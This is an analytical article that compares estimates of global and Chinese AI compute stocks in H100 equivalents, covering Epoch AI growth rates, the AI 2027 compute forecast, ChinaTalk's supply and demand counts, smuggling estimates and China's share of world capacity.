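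*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) gives the newest rate, about 2.5× a year. Growth was much faster in 2023, at roughly 6×, when Nvidia's H100 arrived just after ChatGPT. In the January table, sales rose from 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later. One year at 6× followed by two at 2.5× averages about 3.3× a year, so the two rates are compatible, but projecting 3.3× forward assumes that booms like 2023's will recur. Over two years, using 3.3× instead of 2.5× raises a forecast of quarterly sales by a factor of 1.7.

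The 3.3× may also be slightly too high because the data include sales by Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal, saying that these vendors made up less than 10% of production at that point, but in its own table they account for 25% of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024. Amazon is the largest part of that 25% because the table spreads the year's Trainium2s evenly over four quarters, although You and colleagues note that the chip became available only late in the year. Counting only Nvidia and Google throughout would lower the 3.3× to about 3×.

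None of the three rates directly gives the current growth of the stock, but we can estimate it from sales. Vendors sold about 13 million H100e in 2025, and the stock reached 20 million. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as high, they will add about 32 million H100e, bringing the stock to roughly 50 million by the end of the year, 2.6 times its size a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that computing capacity grew 2.6× over a recent year.

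That projection could be too low. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Its Nvidia data end in July 2026, before the company booked any Rubin sales. Nvidia earned $20 billion from Rubin the following quarter.

### How the AI 2027 forecast has fared

In Dean's compute forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, the world's stock of AI compute grows by a factor of 2.25 a year. The table compares the forecast with Epoch AI's estimates, in millions of H100 equivalents (H100e).

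| | Dean's forecast | Based on Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Production or sales in 2025 | 11 | 13 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | About 40 | About 50 (projected) |

Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was only 10% too low, partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started from a higher stock than Epoch AI's but expected slower growth, with the stock more than doubling in 2025, whereas it nearly tripled in Epoch AI's data. If that gap in growth rates persists, the forecast will fall further behind each year.

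The different definitions of H100e hardly affect the comparison. Dean leaves out the slowest chips, and applying that cutoff to Epoch AI's sales figures removes about 0.9 million H100e, mainly older TPUs, H20s and first-generation Trainiums. Dean also converts chips by total processing performance, which adds as much as 1.8 million if the B300's score uses its fast 4-bit arithmetic. The stock at the end of 2025 would therefore be 19 to 21 million H100e by Dean's definition.

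Dean also assumes an MFU of 40%, the top of the default range for training suggested earlier. If 40 million H100e all trained models at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they would do as much arithmetic as 16 million at full speed. At the central value of 25%, 50 million H100e would do as much as 12.5 million. The world may well have more chips than Dean expected and still do less training with them. A constant MFU doesn't affect growth forecasts, though, because it cancels out of the ratio.

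The scenario depends most on the leading company's computing power, which Dean expected to grow 40-fold while the world's stock grew tenfold. At 2.25× a year, the world's stock would take a little over two years and ten months to grow tenfold, so the company's computing power would have to grow about 3.7× a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around 4× a year in 2024 and 2025. More recently, it estimated that compute spending was growing 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic. Capacity probably grows somewhat faster than spending, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar.

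The forecast for the leading company is therefore roughly on track, because two errors nearly cancel. Dean underestimated growth in the world's stock and overestimated how quickly the leading company's share would rise. Dean expected that share to quadruple, which requires growth of about 1.6× a year. OpenAI's share rose by only about 1.3× in 2025, since its stock grew fourfold while the world's tripled.

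### ChinaTalk's count for China

Aqib Zakaria's count for ChinaTalk adds up every channel through which Chinese organisations can get computing power. All figures are in thousands of H100e.

| Source | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395 | 463 | 570 |
| Smuggled chips | 194 | 452 | 1,345 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 560 | 904 | 1,100 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 600 | 1,026 | 1,800 |
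| Sum | 1,749 | 2,845 | 4,815 |

The figures for legal imports are the most reliable component, because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies and designed most of these chips specifically for China. The H20 contributes 224,000 H100e, the H800 116,000, the A800 (a slightly restricted version of the A100) 38,000, and AMD's chips 22,000. The least certain figure is the 62,000 from A100s sold before October 2022, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide and Zakaria had to estimate how many went to China.

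The count leaves out Nvidia's H200 because the orders were still pending. If Beijing released the roughly 600,000 H200s that later piled up in Hong Kong, the total for legal imports would more than double.

For Chinese designers, Zakaria combined Epoch AI's data on Huawei with company reports and other estimates:

| Designer and chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
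| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 115,000 | 21,700 |

Huawei made about half of the chips but provides 78% of the computing power, so errors in the other rows have little effect on the total. For example, Cambricon's accounts suggest that it sold about 135,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024 and 2025, compared with the 170,000 Cambricon chips in the table. Using the lower number would remove about 9,000 H100e, or 0.3% of the total for China. A similar percentage error in the number of 910Cs would change the total by more than ten times as much.

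The largest and least certain component is the capacity that Chinese companies rent from foreign cloud providers or use in clusters that they or their partners have built abroad. The providers don't reveal how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. Zakaria assigned a range to each known project in Southeast Asia, the United States, Europe and elsewhere, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered projects. A cluster that Oracle and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, have in Johor, Malaysia, affects the result most.

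The million H100e are spread over many sites and owners, so no single training run could use more than a small part of them. This is a better reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use these chips for large-scale training than the one ChinaTalk gives, which is latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. As a reader pointed out in the comments, the latency argument is weak because chips exchange data constantly with each other during training, so if they are in the same building, the distance to Beijing hardly matters. The reader thought that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

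### Testing the stated range

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for China, and the ends of that range almost exactly match the sums in the table's bottom row. The low end of the range for smuggled chips is the sum of 17,500 for 2024 and 176,000 for 2025, and the high end is the sum of 780,000 and 565,000 for the same years.

Adding the ends is correct only if all the errors move together. If they are independent, the square-root rule for combining ranges applies, but without logarithms, because the components are added rather than multiplied. In thousands of H100e, the distances from the median are:

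- Below the median: √(68² + 259² + 344² + 426²) = about 610
- Above the median: √(107² + 893² + 196² + 774²) = about 1,200

This gives a 90% range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million H100e, so the stated range of 1.8 to 4.8 million would contain the true value about 98% of the time.

Adding the medians causes a smaller error. Unlike averages, the medians of skewed quantities generally don't add up to the median of the total. CNAS's estimate for smuggling in 2024 has a median of about 140,000 chips, but a lognormal distribution matching its range has an average of about 270,000, because the range extends so far upwards. The sum of the medians ignores most of that upper tail. Similarly, the medians for 2024 and 2025 in Epoch AI's own smuggling model add up to 639,000 H100e, but its median for both years together is 663,000. For ChinaTalk's total, fitting a skewed distribution to each component and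 combining them raises the median from 2.8 to about 2.9 million, too small a difference to matter.

The errors aren't completely independent, but some of the likely correlations would narrow the range further. A Chinese company that can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has less reason to smuggle them, so a high value for one channel would tend to come with a low value for the other. Analysts may also misclassify chips. If a cluster in Malaysia has secretly sent some of its chips to China, moving them from "used remotely" to "smuggled" changes both components but not the total.

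The ranges for the components may be too narrow, however. Zakaria's median for smuggling in 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after news broke of a single case, an alleged $2.6 billion scheme involving the server maker Supermicro. The allowance for undiscovered projects abroad is even harder to test. ChinaTalk is confident in its total only to within an order of magnitude and writes that "we would be shocked if it were accurate far beyond that". That doesn't fit well with a 90% range whose high end is less than three times its low end.

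A range of 1.8 to 4.8 million is still reasonable to use, because the extra width allows for errors in the component estimates. But that width came from the wrong calculation, and an analyst should instead add an explicit allowance for those errors.

### The estimate from demand

A companion article by Nick Corvino for ChinaTalk works in the opposite direction, inferring China's computing capacity from what is needed to train and run its AI models. Its estimate is also about 2.8 million H100e. The two authors worked separately and compared results only at the end.

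A demand estimate has to assume an MFU and an operating share to convert an amount of work into a number of chips. The supply count needs neither, so an error in either assumption affects only the demand estimate. The two methods are fairly independent in that respect, and their agreement is evidence against a very large error in either. If China had 10 million H100e, both estimates would have to leave out most of them, for different reasons.

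The close match was partly luck, so it doesn't show that the total is accurate to within a few per cent. We don't know how a stock of chips divides its time between training and serving, which leaves a sixfold range for the arithmetic each H100e delivers. If the demand estimate is that uncertain, even two unbiased estimates would come within 5% of each other only about one time in twenty.

The two figures may not measure the same quantity. The supply count includes chips that are in storage, broken or idle. If 65% of the chips are operating, a supply of 2.8 million H100e would leave about 1.8 million in use. A demand estimate of 2.8 million agrees with the supply count only if it also includes chips that are not in use. If it covers only chips in use, the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.5.

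Some errors could also affect both estimates. Nobody outside China knows how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. Cloud computing abroad is another shared problem, because Corvino's method does not show whether a Chinese model runs in Beijing or Johor. The agreement between the estimates supports the total but provides little evidence about how it divides among the four components.

### Three estimates of smuggling

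CNAS estimated smuggling for 2024, and ChinaTalk and Epoch AI have since produced totals for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI published most of the figures side by side:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | From CNAS | 169,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |
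| 90% range for H100e | 13,000–599,000 (2024 only) | 194,000–1.3 million | 294,000–1.6 million |

ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is higher than CNAS's even though both count the same chips. ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100e, while CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, which are worth 0.32 H100e each. Using CNAS's mix would lower ChinaTalk's smuggling total by 37,000 H100e, or 8%.

Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's. About half of the difference comes from a higher chip count and half from a more powerful mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which makes the average chip that year worth 1.7 H100e, compared with 1.4 in ChinaTalk's estimate.

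The three estimates don't conflict, since their ranges overlap heavily, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI based part of its model on CNAS's method and ranges, so their agreement partly reflects shared assumptions.

The low end of ChinaTalk's range looks too low, because publicly alleged smuggling cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100e. Some of the allegations may be false or exaggerated, but Epoch AI is almost certain that the true total is higher, because much smuggling goes undetected. Replacing ChinaTalk's median with Epoch AI's would raise the total for China from 2.8 to about 3.1 million H100e, well inside either version of the range.

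### The official Chinese figure

The Chinese government's figure for the end of 2025, which a ChinaTalk reader cited, is 1,590,000 petaFLOP/s. It comes from a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration. It equals about 1.6 million H100e if it is a 16-bit figure and 0.8 million if it is an 8-bit one.

A comparison with the chip counts favours the 16-bit reading of the official figure. That figure presumably covers only computing power in China, so the rented chips abroad must be subtracted from ChinaTalk's total. This leaves 1.8 million H100e, or 1.4 million without smuggled chips, and the 16-bit reading falls between these two estimates.

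The 8-bit reading is harder to reconcile with the chip counts. Huawei's chips alone come to about 700,000 H100e, which would leave only 100,000 for every other chip in the country, but legal imports add up to more than 400,000. The reading could still be right if the government counted only chips in operation. If 60% were operating, the 1.4 million H100e from legal imports and Chinese designers would come to about 0.8 million.

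The 16-bit reading is therefore more likely. It gives some support to ChinaTalk's count of the chips in China but no evidence about the million H100e abroad. Most of the difference between 1.6 million and 2.8 million comes from what the two figures cover, so it doesn't show that either is badly wrong.

### Owned by, located in or accessible to China

China has about 6%, 10% or 14% of the world's AI computing power, depending on which chips count as China's. The lowest figure comes from a New York Times report, quoted in the chip industry newsletter *Weekly*, that Chinese companies had roughly 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei's chips add up to the same number, which suggests that the newspaper's figure leaves out smuggled chips and those of smaller Chinese designers.

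Adding the remaining groups one at a time connects this figure to ChinaTalk's total:

| Chips included | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Also other Chinese designers' chips | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Also smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Also chips abroad, used remotely | 2.85 million | 14% |

The third row covers the chips located in China. Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling would raise that figure to 2 million H100e, or 10%. Epoch AI also puts China's share at about 10% based on customs and production data, although that estimate extends into 2026. ChinaTalk describes the share in the last row as about an eighth, but 2.85 million out of 20 million is closer to a seventh.

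The same chip can count in one row but not another. An H20 that Tencent bought legally and installed in Shanghai counts in every row. A smuggled B200 in Shenzhen counts only in the last two, even if a Chinese company owns it. Chips that ByteDance rents from Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, count only in the last row, because they are outside China and belong to an American company.

Shares based on access can also add up to more than 100%. A cloud provider in Malaysia may rent the same chips to American and Chinese customers at different times, so those chips count toward both countries' shares. Shares based on ownership or location add up to 100% as long as each chip has one owner and one location.

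The right measure depends on the question. An estimate of what Chinese developers can do today should include rented chips, which make up more than a third of the total. If the United States cut off access to foreign clouds, the 1.8 million H100e in China would remain. The ownership figure is the best documented of the three, so it is useful for tracking changes over time.

China's share of the world's AI computing capacity fell from roughly 15% at the beginning of 2024 to 6% two years later. According to *Weekly*, Chinese companies had about 244,000 H100e at the start of that period, and their holdings nearly quintupled by the end of it. The world's stock grew about thirteenfold, from 1.6 million H100e in Epoch AI's table to 20 million. Including smuggled chips would make the fall in China's share less steep, because most of the smuggling took place in those two years, but the share would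 still have dropped by several percentage points.
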